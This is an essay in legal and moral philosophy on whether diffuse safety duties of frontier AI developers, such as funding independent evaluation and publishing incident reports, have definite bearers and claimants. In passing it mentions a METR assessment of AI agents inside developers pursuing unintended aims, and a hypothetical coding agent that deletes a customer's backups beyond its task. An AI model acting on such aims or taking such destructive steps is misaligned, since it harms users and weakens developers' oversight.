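# Can Shared AI Safety Duties Be Assigned to Particular Developers?

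## The parts of a duty, and two safety duties that AI developers may share

A duty is a requirement to do something or to refrain from doing it. Most everyday duties fall on a particular person or organization, such as a borrower's duty to repay a lender or an employer's duty to pay staff. Some of the duties that people now ascribe to the makers of advanced AI are harder to assign. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are usually called frontier developers. The boundary of the frontier is partly a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, while regulators more often use computing power or revenue, which are easier to administer.

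Proposals for these companies often include duties to pay for outside evaluation of their models and to publish data on incidents in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Nearly everyone would gain if the companies did both, but it is often unclear which company has to act, how much it has to do, and who could complain if it did nothing.

### Four questions about a duty

Kramer's *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* uses the example of Mary, who owes John £100. Suppose the money is due on Monday. Her duty then has four definite parts. Mary is the duty-bearer, the person who must act. She must pay £100 on Monday. She owes the payment to John, the claimant, whom she wrongs if she keeps the money. John may also enforce the duty by demanding payment and taking her to court, an entitlement that lawyers call standing.

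The last two questions have the same answer here and are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. A prosecutor, for example, can bring a case over a theft without having lost anything. The claimant may also differ from the person the duty is about. Kramer imagines a country whose law requires adults to report their own parents to a surveillance agency for grumbling about the government. One such adult, John, has a duty that concerns his parents, but he owes it to the agency. His parents have no claim to be informed on.

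Some duties leave one of the four questions unanswered. Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, discusses the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick's example of a right for which no one bears the matching duty. Under Scotland's Succession Act of 1964, the children of a person who dies without a will have a right to the estate, but no one has a duty to hand it over until somebody becomes executor. Jonker replies that a duty can attach to an indefinite person, someone picked out only by a description, who in this case is whoever becomes the executor. With charity, the claimant is missing instead. On the common view, a well-off person ought to give something to the poor, but no particular poor person can demand the money.

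The two gaps need different remedies. Appointing an executor gives the Scottish children someone to claim from, but finding a second donor would not give the poor person a claim on either donor. A duty can have both gaps at once. Here, a diffuse duty is one that has no identified claimant and that several parties could discharge, though nobody has told any of them to.

The third question also involves the distinction between directed and undirected duties. A directed duty is owed to a claimant, who holds a claim-right in return. On Jonker's definition, S has a claim-right against T that T do something if and only if T owes S a duty to do it. An undirected duty would bind its bearer without being owed to anyone. Joseph Raz's example is a duty to respect works of art, though philosophers disagree about how far such duties extend.

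### Hohfeld's table

Much confusion about duties comes from loose use of the word "right". In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, the American legal theorist Hohfeld (1913) found that judges used it for four different things, sometimes within a single passage. He paired each of the four with a counterpart, so that each pair describes one relation between two parties from both sides. Hohfeld wrote "privilege" where many later writers, including Kramer, write "liberty".

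| First party | Second party | What the relation amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | Duty | The second party owes the first some act or restraint |
| Liberty | No-right | The first party may do something, and the second has no claim that it refrain |
| Power | Liability | The first party can change the second's duties, rights or other legal positions |
| Immunity | Disability | The second party cannot change the first's legal positions |

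If X has a claim-right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off. These are two descriptions of the same fact. X also has a liberty to walk on the land, and Y has a no-right, meaning that Y has no claim that X keep out. A person can have a liberty with respect to some people but not others. Hohfeld imagines that X owns a shrimp salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X then loses the liberty to eat it with respect to Y but keeps it with respect to everyone else, so eating the salad would wrong only Y.

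The lower half of the table deals with changes to positions such as these. If A posts B a letter offering to sell land for $10,000, B can bind both of them to the sale by posting an acceptance. B therefore has a power, and A has a liability, which here means only that A's legal position can be changed and doesn't imply fault or damages. Hohfeld reckoned that if the land is worth $15,000, B's power is worth about $5,000. An immunity is freedom from a power. X's neighbour cannot sell X's land, so X has an immunity and the neighbour has a disability. A sheriff with a court's writ of execution can sell it, so X has a liability towards the sheriff.

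Powers matter for AI developers because they explain how a party acquires a new duty. A Virginia statute once made free white men between 21 and 60 "liable to serve as jurors". On Hohfeld's reading, each man had a liability to have a duty created, and the duty to serve arose only when the litigants and court officers took the steps that called him. Another legal writer, Wyman, had held that a business such as an inn owes every member of the public a duty to serve, though he admitted that such a duty was hard to fit into the legal system. Hohfeld answered that each traveller has a power to impose a duty on the innkeeper by asking for a room and offering to pay, and that the innkeeper has no present duty to the public at large.

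In law, a frontier developer whom no statute or contract yet binds is in much the same position as the juror before the call. A legislature can create a duty for the companies in its jurisdiction. A developer can also take on a duty by contract, which it then owes to the other party, or receive one by appointment, as an executor does. Each of these steps is an assignment, meaning an act or rule that turns a diffuse duty into the stated duty of a party one can name or describe. Unlike in the innkeeper's case, a member of the public cannot create a duty to evaluate a model by turning up and asking. Nor can one developer impose a duty on a rival without the rival's agreement. Anyone who wants an assignment has to find a party with the power to make it. Theories of duty disagree on the separate question of whether developers have a moral duty before any assignment.

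### Imperfect duties and group agents

A duty can also leave partly open what its bearer must do. Schroeder, in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, contrasts a loan with charity. The borrower must pay an exact sum to a specific person, often at a specific time, and that is a perfect duty. Charity requires people to give something but leaves them some choice about how much and to whom. Philosophers call this kind of duty imperfect, and the choice it leaves is its latitude. A person can also be more charitable than morality requires, whereas nobody can repay more than the debt, since the extra is a gift. Philosophers agree on little beyond this. Schroeder points to a survey that found eight accounts of imperfect duty and still left several out. Some of these define an imperfect duty as one without a claimant, and an older tradition, going back to Hugo Grotius in the seventeenth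 century, defines it as one that nobody may force the bearer to fulfil. It is clearer to call a duty imperfect only when it has latitude, because a duty can have latitude and still be owed to a definite claimant. Someone who has promised a friend dinner some time this year may choose the evening and the restaurant, but owes the dinner to that friend.

The bearer of a duty may also be an organisation. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that group agents really exist, over and above the individuals who compose them. Here, a group agent is a group with its own procedure for making decisions, such as a company or a state. When a company's board votes to spend money, the company has decided, even if three directors voted against. OpenAI and Google are each group agents. Listing OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta together does not make the four a group agent, because it does not give them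 a shared procedure for making decisions. So when a campaigner says that "frontier developers" should fund evaluation, the phrase may not refer to anything that can decide to do so.

### What independent evaluation involves

In an independent evaluation, people from outside a company test its AI models and examine how it handles their risks. Brundage and colleagues want these outsiders to have deep access to non-public information so that they can verify a developer's safety and security claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* after a pilot of this kind. It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the developers would pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning a model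 writes before it answers.

A developer cannot publish everything for the public to judge, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives this reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) for granting a METR team employee-like access.

The work takes time and scarce specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations devoted to it probably employed only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI. METR had somewhere between 21 and 50 people, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Deeper evaluations cost more because the evaluators check more of the company's claims. The developer that pays bears a cost that a less careful rival avoids, while much of the benefit goes to others. For example, evaluators who work with several developers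 can pass a good safeguard from one to the next, or notice a weakness that several of them share.

The value of an evaluation also depends on how the evaluator is funded. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported in September that Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, though it said in the same announcement that funding should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which yet exists. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is in tension with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the same day, whose more than 100 signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial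 business with the companies they evaluate. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported questions about the independence of the whole field and the state of its science.

### What incident data are

Incident data are records of times when an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A useful record would cover which system was running, what it was doing, what went wrong and what the developer changed afterwards. Suppose a customer tells a coding agent to tidy a folder and the agent deletes the backups as well. Other developers may train their agents in similar ways, and a published account would let them test for the same fault before it affects another customer. The public could better judge what to trust an agent with. Insurers would also have more information; Brundage and colleagues note that some currently exclude AI-related harms altogether.

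The record should include near-misses. In aviation, where incident reporting is mandatory, they are often early signs of a failure. A single company may see only one odd event and think little of it, but five companies could find a pattern by comparing their records.

Publishing a record costs far less money than an evaluation does, and the risk is mostly to the reputation of the company that publishes it. Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash against a reported incident can give developers a reason to obscure what happened. Yet keeping quiet protects the industry poorly, since one notorious failure can damage trust in every company, as the 2008 milk scandal in China did for food producers. Each developer therefore has good reason to want the others to publish their reports, but some reason to withhold its own.

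### The four questions applied

| | Repaying a loan | Paying for independent evaluation | Publishing incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The borrower | Perhaps each developer for its own models; for a common fund, nobody in particular | Perhaps the developer of the system involved; for a common record, nobody in particular |
| What must they do? | Pay a fixed sum on a fixed date | Amount and depth unsettled | Choice of incidents, detail and timing unsettled |
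| To whom do they owe it? | The lender | No identified claimant | No identified claimant |
| Who may enforce it? | The lender | Nobody, unless a contract or law provides for it | Nobody, unless a contract or law provides for it |

For evaluation, the answer to the first question depends on how one describes the duty. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls on all frontier companies to embed evaluators. If each company must do this for its own models, the duty has definite bearers. But a company that meets it alone will probably choose and pay its own examiner, an arrangement that Anthropic uses but says should not be the norm. A common fund would make examiners more independent of the companies they examine, but no one has given any developer the task of starting one or said how much each should contribute.

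It is more obvious who should report incident data, because each incident involves a particular developer's system and that developer usually has the facts, though not always all of them. One company may train the model, another may build the product around it, and an outside researcher may discover the fault. Someone must also keep a common record that makes the reports comparable, and the facts of a single incident don't determine who that should be. A statute that requires reports has to settle these points by naming or describing the reporter.

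The two duties are alike on the claimant's side. The customer who lost the backups may have a claim to compensation, but that does not by itself mean the developer owes that customer a published report. Other developers and the public stand to gain from the report, but theories of rights differ on whether that is enough to make them claimants.

It is also unclear who can enforce a duty, even when a developer has made a public promise. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this as a voluntary step but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The assessors can hold OpenAI to their contracts, and anyone can criticise the shortfall from the pledge, but it is hard to say who could demand the missing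 access as something OpenAI owes them.

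## Can a duty be owed to no one in particular?

If nobody can demand the missing access from OpenAI, that may be because the duty is owed to no one. Some philosophers of rights think this is impossible. Hohfeld paired claim-rights with duties, and if the two always come together, every duty is owed to somebody. Whether that follows depends on what the pairing covers.

### What correlativity covers

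Philosophers call the pairing of claim-rights with duties correlativity, and Jonker's definition of a claim-right states it exactly: S has a claim-right against T that T do X if and only if T owes S a duty to do X. This covers only directed duties, so it does not rule out undirected ones. Suppose T has a duty to do X but owes it to nobody. Then, whoever S is, T does not owe S the duty and S has no claim-right. Both sides of the definition are false, so the definition still holds.

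Kramer (2024), in *Rights and Right-Holding*, defends a stronger thesis, the Correlativity Axiom, which adds that every duty has at least one matching claim-right. This would rule out undirected duties. Preda (2026), in a review titled *Matthew Kramer, Rights and Right-holding*, finds no evidence for this addition in Hohfeld, who insisted only that X's claim-right against Y is equivalent to Y's duty toward X. Frydrych (2017) points out in *Rights Correlativity* that whether a right and a duty must exist together is a different question from whether the right is the reason for the duty. For example, a state may have a right to its citizens' taxes even if the reason for taxing them is that people need hospitals.

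Raz used the duty to respect works of art to argue against correlativity. The duty comes from the value of art. A painting has no rights, and the duty does not seem to derive from anyone else's rights, so Raz concluded that some duties match no right. Jonker replies that this argument doesn't refute correlativity, because the duty to respect art is undirected, meaning that it is owed to no one. A collector who burns a masterpiece he owns may do wrong, but if he didn't owe it to anyone to preserve the painting, correlativity doesn't imply that anyone had a right to its preservation.

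To refute the thesis, Raz needs a duty that one person owes to another who has no right to its performance. Friendship comes closer to providing one. People seem to owe it to a friend to listen after a bad day, yet it sounds strange to say that the friend has a right to this. Jonker suspects this is because people associate rights with force, and forcing someone to listen would ruin the friendship. But a friend can still fairly object if the listener is absorbed in a television advert, and a claim-right puts its holder in a position to make that kind of objection.

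Jonker's reply treats the duty to respect art as undirected, and a developer's duty to pay for evaluation might be undirected too. *On Prepositional Duties* (Hayward 2013) gives another reason to take this possibility seriously. The word "duty" originally referred to what was due to someone, such as a payment to a creditor, and a debt with no creditor makes no sense. But people can readily understand a duty as something one ought to do, whether or not it is owed to anyone.

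### Perry's abstract duties

In *Correlativity*, Perry (2009) looked for a counterexample in private law, where most duties have claimants. Perry thought earlier critics had mostly failed because they overlooked somebody who could hold the right. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, contains what Perry calls abstract duties: duties that forbid a kind of conduct without referring to specific victims.

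Suppose a factory carelessly poisons a well in 2026, and a child conceived in 2028 is born with an injury caused by the poison. According to Perry, tort law allows plaintiffs to recover for harm from a breach that occurred before they acquired legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights. The factory breached its duty in 2026, when there was no child to hold a right. The child's right to compensation arose later, together with a new duty to pay it. Perry concludes that the original duty need not have matched any right.

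A defender of correlativity can look for an overlooked claimant. The factory probably owed a duty to the people who were already drinking from the well, but that doesn't explain why the child can recover for the child's own injury. The defender can also deny that a right-holder must already exist. Kramer counts all future generations among the beings who can hold claim-rights. Perry could reply that a court must apply its own rules about legal personality, not Kramer's list.

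Jonker has a more general answer. A woman knows that unless she uses birth control, she will have a child who suffers agony throughout life. She has a duty to use it, but there is no child yet to owe it to. Jonker argues that she owes it to whoever would otherwise be born. Jonker thinks this person's right has a point even if she does her duty and no child is ever born, because it reminds her that she would have to answer to someone. People likewise have good reason to lock their doors even if no thief ever comes. On this account, the factory could owe its duty to whoever would suffer from the water.

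The law of compensation supports this answer. Kurki (2018), in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, imagines that Gilly injures a baby, Sam, and must pay £5,000. If Gilly's original duty had no claimant, it is hard to see why she should now owe money to Sam in particular. Kurki aims the argument at theorists who deny that babies have rights, but it also counts against Perry. The factory pays the child because it wronged the child, and that wrong is hard to explain if the duty had nothing to do with the child until the injury.

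Kurki allows that one sort of duty to pay might be undirected. If Gilly agrees in a settlement to give £5,000 to a charity of her choice, no particular charity can say that the money is owed to it. A developer that must pay for evaluation but may pick any evaluator has a similar duty.

### The garden and the park

Carl drives across Ann's garden and then across a public park where Beth is playing. He flattens Ann's roses and leaves deep ruts in the park's grass, but he never comes close enough to Beth to endanger her.

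Carl has wronged Ann. She could have given him permission beforehand, and she can now demand an apology and the price of the roses. According to Jonker, S has a right that T do something if and only if T wrongs S by inappropriately failing to do it. The word "inappropriately" allows for emergencies. If Carl had swerved into the garden to avoid a cyclist, he would have infringed Ann's right without wronging her, and he might still owe her for the roses.

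In the park, Carl has breached a duty that serves everyone who goes there. Beth is worse off because she now has a rougher place to play. But she could not have given Carl permission to drive on the grass, and if she forgives him, he still has to answer to the rest of the town. If he had nearly hit her, he would have wronged her by breaching a separate duty not to endanger her.

A developer whose agent deletes a customer's backups stands to that customer as Carl stands to Ann. If the developer then hides the incident, other users lose a protection they would have had, much as Beth loses part of her playground. Beth may have a claim against Carl, because he may have owed it to each visitor to leave the park alone. Or he may have owed it to the town that owns the park. Deciding whom he owed it to requires an account of what makes somebody a claimant.

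### Control and interest

Will theorists hold that a duty is owed to whoever controls it. Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, lists the three powers that H. L. A. Hart thought made up full control: waiving the duty, enforcing it after a breach, and waiving the compensation due for the breach. Ann has all three over Carl's duty to keep off her garden. The town has them over his duty to keep off the park: it can let a maintenance truck onto the grass, sue Carl for the damage, or waive the compensation he owes. Beth has none of them. A person with only some of the powers still counts as a claimant, though a less typical one.

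The will theory gives poor results where people can't or may not waive or enforce the duties owed to them. A patient in a coma can do neither, yet a thief who robs the patient seems to breach a duty to them. Employees may have a right to safe working conditions that they are not free to give up. Sreenivasan thinks the theory cannot overcome these objections.

Interest theorists look instead for the person who would typically benefit from the duty, even if that person doesn't benefit in a particular case. Kramer imagines a son who must pay his mother a monthly sum, which leaves her so listless that she starts drinking heavily. She still has a right to the money, because such payments are usually good for the people who receive them. But this theory can produce too many claimants. If you promise your brother to pay your sister £100, and she intends to spend it on her child, the child benefits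 too, but few people would say that you owe the £100 to the child.

Kramer uses what he calls Bentham's test, after Jeremy Bentham, to limit how many people have a claim-right. In its 1998 version, a person had a claim-right if proving a detriment to that person was enough to prove a breach of the duty. Sreenivasan objected that this would give a claim-right to a doting grandmother. If she is worse off because her grandson did not receive the £100 due to him, proving her loss also proves the breach.

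Kramer's 2010 version relies on minimally sufficient sets of facts, which prove the breach and contain only facts the proof needs. Someone has a claim-right if at least one such set includes a typical detriment that they undergo at the hands of the duty-bearer. This test excludes the grandmother, because one can prove that her grandson went unpaid without mentioning her feelings. Kurki's example is Mary, who lives on social security and buys her food from the only grocery shop in the area. If the state fails to pay her, the shop loses trade. To prove the breach, one has to show that the state had to pay Mary by a certain date and did not. The shop's losses are unnecessary to the proof, so the right belongs to Mary, not the shopkeeper.

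Kramer first asked who typically benefits from a duty, then used the test to remove unsuitable candidates. Kurki bases the interest theory on the test alone. In Kurki's version, X holds the right that matches an existing duty if and only if X is capable of holding rights and a minimally sufficient set of facts for a breach of that duty includes something typically detrimental to beings like X. Kurki argues that this single step gives the same results as Kramer's two.

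Whether Beth has a claim depends on how one words Carl's duty. If he had a duty not to drive on the grass, tyre marks are enough to prove the breach, and she has no claim. If he had a duty not to spoil the park for its visitors, proving the breach requires mentioning the visitors, who include Beth.

Hayward argues that there is no neutral way to choose between the will and interest theories when they conflict. According to Valentini's *Rethinking moral claim rights* (2023), Siegfried Van Duffel denies that the theories are rivals, because he thinks each describes a different kind of right. On either view, it makes sense to ask both who controls a developer's duty and whom it protects.

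### Four possible claimants of a developer's duty

Suppose a frontier developer has a duty to spend $10 million a year on independent evaluation and to publish a report on each serious incident within thirty days. It might owe these duties to no one, to the public as a body, to the state, or to whoever would be harmed if it did nothing.

| Possible claimant | Will theory | Interest theory with Bentham's test |
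|---|---|---|
| No one | Yes, until somebody gains control over the duty | Yes, if a breach can be proved without showing a typical detriment to anyone |
| The public as a body | No, because it cannot waive or enforce anything except through a state | Not as one body, though perhaps each member separately |
| The state | Yes, once officials can waive or enforce the duty | For Kramer, yes, whenever the duty is a legal one |
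| Whoever would be harmed | Not beforehand, but possibly afterwards if that person can sue | Yes, if proof of the breach has to include the harm |

Before any law or contract exists, nobody has Hart's powers over either duty. Neither a customer nor a rival company can excuse the developer from evaluating its models, for example. On the will theory, both duties are therefore undirected for now. The theory also merges the question of who the claimant is with that of who may enforce the duty. A campaigner who accepts it can't use the claim that the developer already owes users an evaluation to argue that they should have the power to sue, because on this theory the developer owes them nothing until they have some such power.

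Bentham's test gives a different answer if the $10 million must go to a named evaluator. To prove a breach, one shows that the developer had to pay the evaluator and did not. Kurki counts a withheld benefit as a detriment, so the evaluator has a claim-right to the money. The people the evaluation would have protected have no claim-right, like the shopkeeper, because the proof doesn't need to mention them. This is a strange result for a duty whose purpose is their safety. If the developer may choose its evaluator, no particular evaluator has lost a payment it was due, and the duty again appears to have no claimant.

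Kramer would not accept that, because his axiom requires a claimant for every duty. His 2024 book deals with the same difficulty in duties of charity. As Preda explains, Kramer thinks donors owe such a duty to one or another of the various charities, and also to the system of governance if the law imposes it. They also owe it to themselves, because acting as morality requires is typically good for human beings on balance. Preda replies that Hohfeld's relations were supposed to hold between two different parties, and that having demanding duties doesn't seem to be in people's interest.

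Kramer's argument is harder to apply to a company, since what is typically good for human beings may not be good for OpenAI or Google. And a developer that owes an evaluation to itself is unlikely to complain if the evaluation isn't done. Green's review for Jotwell, *Non-Justificatory Theories of Rights* (2026), defends Kramer by arguing that the theory is not meant to justify duties. One first establishes by other means that a duty exists, then asks who holds the matching right. Green accepts that rights identified in this way do not help justify the duty. So even if Kramer can find a right-holder for every duty, that gives a developer no additional reason to think it has the duty.

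Jonker describes two other ways to find claimants for a duty of aid, such as a duty to give a tenth of one's income to those most in need. The first, R. Jay Wallace's, is that the giver owes every needy person a fair effort to relieve the group's need, but not the money itself. The second is that the giver owes the money to some needy people whom the giver has yet to choose. Similarly, the developer might owe every user a reasonable effort to have its models checked, or owe $10 million to an evaluator it has not yet selected. Jonker thinks only further moral argument can show which reading is right for a given duty. The choice affects who could complain, since any user could do so on Wallace's approach.

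On the will theory, the public as a body is a poor candidate for being owed a duty, because it has no procedure of its own for waiving one. Hart's later work gives only limited support for treating the state as the public's representative. He allowed that a representative may exercise powers that belong to an infant, but partly because children take over these powers when they grow up, without anyone having to transfer them. The public has no comparable point at which it would take over its powers from the state.

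Interest theorists can treat a duty to the public as a set of duties to its individual members. Kramer, in *Hohfeld and Some Missed Opportunities*, analyses a duty owed "to the world" as one that its bearer owes separately to every other person in the jurisdiction. This analysis fits incident reporting fairly well. If the developer must inform the public and does not, each person goes without information that the developer should have given them. If it only has to file a confidential report and fails to, the breach leaves the regulator uninformed, and other people's loss is not part of it.

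Nicolas Cornell, whose argument Jonker discusses, worries about giving rights to so many people. In one example, a worker lies to a customer, saying that a bridge has reopened. A colleague overhears, tries to cross the bridge that evening during an asthma attack, and finds it closed. Cornell thinks the worker has wronged the colleague but has not violated the colleague's rights, because if the colleague had a right, so would everyone else who might have overheard. With so many right-holders, none of them would really control what the worker may say, and the worker would not know whose interests to consider. A developer that owed its incident reports to every member of the public would face the same problem, since one user might want full technical details and another might fear that criminals would exploit those details.

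The state is a more manageable claimant. On the will theory, it becomes one as soon as a statute lets officials grant exemptions or penalise a breach. Kramer goes further, holding that people owe every legal duty, including the duty to pay taxes, to the system of governance that imposed it. Preda notes that this assumes a system of governance can hold rights. Hayward separates a duty's source from its counterparty. A developer might owe its reports to the state in the sense that the state ordered them, while its users are the people it wrongs by withholding them.

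Cruft (2022) thinks that lawmakers may pick any claimant they like. They could decide that the state's duty to pay child benefit is owed to the parents' neighbours, or even to the village cat, and non-payment would then legally wrong the cat. If Cruft is right, a legislature could make AI users the claimants of incident reports simply by providing for it. Until a legislature acts, though, the state's claim has little support, because both Kramer's argument and Hayward's distinction presuppose that an authority has already imposed the duty.

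### Whoever would be harmed

Jonker answers Cornell that the worker owed the truth to one indefinite person, whoever might foreseeably rely on the lie. Jonker illustrates this with a trap. X lives in a country whose law gives people outside its borders no standing to sue, and sets a trap on the border. Y crosses, the trap injures Y, and Y can now sue because Y is inside the country. Before crossing, Y had no legal right against X, not even a conditional one. Yet X surely had a legal duty not to injure anyone who crossed. Jonker concludes that X owed this duty to whoever crosses the border.

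Before anyone crosses the border, no further fact about the people outside it would make one of them the claimant. This differs from X simply not knowing the claimant's name. In an arson case that Kurki discusses, the court can prove the crime without knowing who owned the house, but the house has an owner, and further facts will reveal who it is.

A rival, conditional reading avoids indefinite people. If any particular person crosses the border, X owes that person a duty not to set the trap. Until somebody crosses, X owes this duty to no one, and Y acquires a right upon crossing. Jonker finds it odd that X would have no duty in the meantime, given that X already has a binding reason not to set the trap. A defender of the conditional reading can say that X has a potential duty. Jonker admits that the two readings then differ little, and that they may be different notations for the same thing.

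The position of the "if" matters, however. In another version, X already owes each person a duty not to injure them if they cross. Y would then have a right before crossing, which the law in the example does not allow.

One could also say that X has a duty but owes it to nobody. Jonker rejects this view for private law, where a person who breaches a duty must apologise to someone in particular and compensate them. But Jonker grants that it may be persuasive for public-law duties. A statutory duty to publish incident reports would usually belong to public law, so Jonker's argument leaves open the possibility that developers would owe it to no one.

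Neither theory of rights gives strong support to an indefinite claimant in the case of incident reports. On the will theory, a person who has yet to be picked out has no claim, because they cannot waive or enforce the duty. Bentham's test also counts against a claim, because one can prove that the developer missed the thirty-day deadline without mentioning a later victim. The result of that test changes if the developer has a duty not to let a fault it knows about injure users, because proving a breach would then require showing that a user was injured. Jonker leaves open whether either theory can accommodate indefinite claimants, but suspects that both can.

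Such a claimant is in any case easier to find for incident reports than for evaluation. Suppose a developer conceals the deleted backups, and two months later another company's agent destroys a second customer's files through the same fault. The second customer can point to the missing report and explain how it would have helped. If a developer skips an evaluation, it is much harder to say afterwards whom it harmed, whereas the victim of the border trap is easy to identify. The evaluators might have missed the fault, or the company might have ignored their advice, and most of the benefit might have been a slightly lower risk for a very large number of people.

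The second customer also knows whom to blame, since one developer had the facts and concealed them. People who suffer because there is no common fund for evaluation may have an equally serious complaint, but they cannot say which developer should have started the fund.

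## The view that no one can claim an unassigned duty

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that nobody has a right to a good or service until it is clear who must provide it. On her view, if it was unclear which developer should have started the fund, nobody had a right to it. Philosophers call this argument the claimability objection. O'Neill directed it at human rights to food, housing and health care, but the reasoning extends to other benefits that several parties could provide and none has been told to.

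### O'Neill's argument

Rettig (2022), in *Defending the “claimability objection” from non-conventional arguments*, divides the objection into a condition on rights and a finding that some supposed rights fail it. Collins (2016), in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, explains why they fail. Together they give this argument:

1. A person has a right to something only if it is sufficiently clear who bears the matching duty, so that there is someone to claim it from.
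2. No person, company or state can supply food, housing or health care to everyone who needs it. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so nobody owes these goods to everyone.
3. Each provider could help some of the people in need, but until an institution allocates the task, nothing settles which provider must help which person.
4. Until then, no particular person in need has a right to the goods.

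Suppose a region has ten doctors, a thousand patients and no health service. Every doctor ought to treat some of the patients, but none could treat them all. A patient whom nobody has seen goes to a doctor who has spent the day treating other people. She has done her duty, so the patient can't say that she owed him treatment. If a health service then puts him on her list, he has a claim against her.

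The patient could have named all ten doctors from the start, but he had no rule that paired him with one of them. Similarly, frontier developers are few and well known, yet a list of their names does not determine which company must start a common fund.

Rights against interference avoid the problem. Everyone can refrain from torturing everyone else at all times, so a person can claim this restraint from anybody. Collins notes that the problem returns if the victim wants a third party to stop the torture, since protecting people is demanding and no one can protect everybody.

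O'Neill does not conclude that the ten doctors may go home, because she thinks people can have a duty that no one can claim. She distinguishes obligations to all others, obligations to specified others, and obligations to others who are neither all nor specified, such as the obligation to care for children. Nobody could look after every child, and the obligation does not specify in advance which children to look after. Until social arrangements connect particular children to particular adults, no child has a right to a given adult's care, and nobody can claim or waive that care. People must still care for children, but they may choose which children to help and how.

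O'Neill calls such obligations imperfect, and she thinks they bind people even though no right matches them. In *Justice without Ethics* (2017), she criticised the now common belief that justice rests on objective standards while the rest of ethics reflects only individual choices or shared customs. So even though the objection shows that nobody has a right to the money, a developer that spends nothing on evaluation could not use that as an excuse, because it still has the duty.

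### Does a right need a known duty-bearer?

Interest theorists such as Raz, James Griffin and John Tasioulas reject the first step because they think a person can have a right even if it is not yet clear who must fulfil it. In *The Claimability Condition* (2019), Rettig finds neither their reasons nor O'Neill's convincing but defends the condition on a different ground. Rights are supposed to guide action, and a right cannot do so if it is indeterminate who has to act. For example, none of the ten doctors can work out what to do from the fact that someone must treat the patient.

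If an interest theorist answers that the right does require the government to organise a health service, then the patient has a claim against the government. The government is a definite duty-bearer, so the example no longer shows that a right can exist without one.

Rettig's argument is also an objection to some duties. If a right without a known bearer guides nobody, neither does the statement that somebody ought to start an evaluation fund. O'Neill's obligation to care for children is different, because it binds every agent and leaves open only which children to care for. A diffuse duty is therefore easier to defend if one can restate it as something each developer must do.

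Etinson (2013), in *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction*, thinks O'Neill's condition is too narrow. Whether someone can claim a right depends on more than who bears the duty, so the objection should apply to abstract rights in general, not only to welfare rights. For example, Raz holds that in modern states, with their complex bureaucracies, the right to political participation requires a government to publish its plans before it decides on them. The duty-bearer is obvious, but someone who knew only that people have a right to participate could not work out what the government had to publish or when.

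Jonker matches Raz's right with an equally unspecified duty to do whatever secures political participation. This keeps rights paired with duties, but a citizen who wants to see a particular document must still argue that participation requires releasing it.

Etinson also doubts that a right must be claimable at all, and defends abstract rights as coherent and useful. A general right to know about AI failures might be useful in the same way, by giving legislators a goal to write detailed rules for. It would not entitle a user to demand a report from a particular developer by a set date.

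Another reply is that one right can correspond to many duties. Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, attributes this view to Henry Shue, Tasioulas and Cruft. On their view, the right not to be tortured corresponds to duties not to torture, to aid victims and to prosecute torturers. A right to food might then exist before any institution has decided who must supply food to whom, because everyone has a duty not to destroy another person's only means of subsistence.

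Phillips objects that this view cannot account for a partial waiver. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's backups, and the customer tells the developer that it need not explain the fault but must still pay for the loss. If a single right covered both duties, the customer would have either kept it or given it up, and neither description fits. Phillips therefore pairs each duty with its own right. If that is correct, a claim to compensation does not establish a claim to a published report, which has to pass O'Neill's test separately.

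### Looking for a duty-bearer without an allocation

Other philosophers accept that a right needs a duty-bearer and look for one whose duty doesn't depend on an institution assigning it. One candidate is the dominant institution a person lives under. Collins tests this with health care in Gaza, where it was doubtful whether Hamas could provide adequate care, since Egypt and Israel controlled what medical equipment crossed the border. If Hamas could not provide it, Hamas had no duty to. Naming all three as duty-bearers doesn't solve the problem, because none could guarantee the care alone. Each might owe Gazans some help, or an attempt to coordinate with the others, but a right to health care requires more than that.

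Another candidate for the bearer of the duty is humanity, or the affluent, as a whole. Collins replies that this would condemn the wrong people. If four developers together owed the public a common incident record, and three handed over everything they had while the fourth handed over nothing, it would be unfair to say that the three had wronged the public. Anyone who wanted to force the group to comply would also have to pressure the fourth company in particular, which suggests that the duty belonged to each company separately.

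The duty-bearer might also be the state. Tomalty (2014), in *The force of the claimability objection to the human right to subsistence*, argues that the conventional reading of this right cannot be defended against the objection either by rejecting the claimability condition or by insisting that the right is claimable. Tomalty defends a "practical" reading instead. Kahn (2020), in *Beyond Claim-Rights*, cites Tomalty as recommending that states bear the duties that match human rights, but objects that many governments lack the means to fulfil all of these duties.

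This objection has less force for incident data, since a reporting scheme costs a government far less than a health service. But a government may have little power over a developer based abroad. Even where it has that power, the public's claim would be on the state to create a scheme, and a developer would owe nobody a report until the scheme existed.

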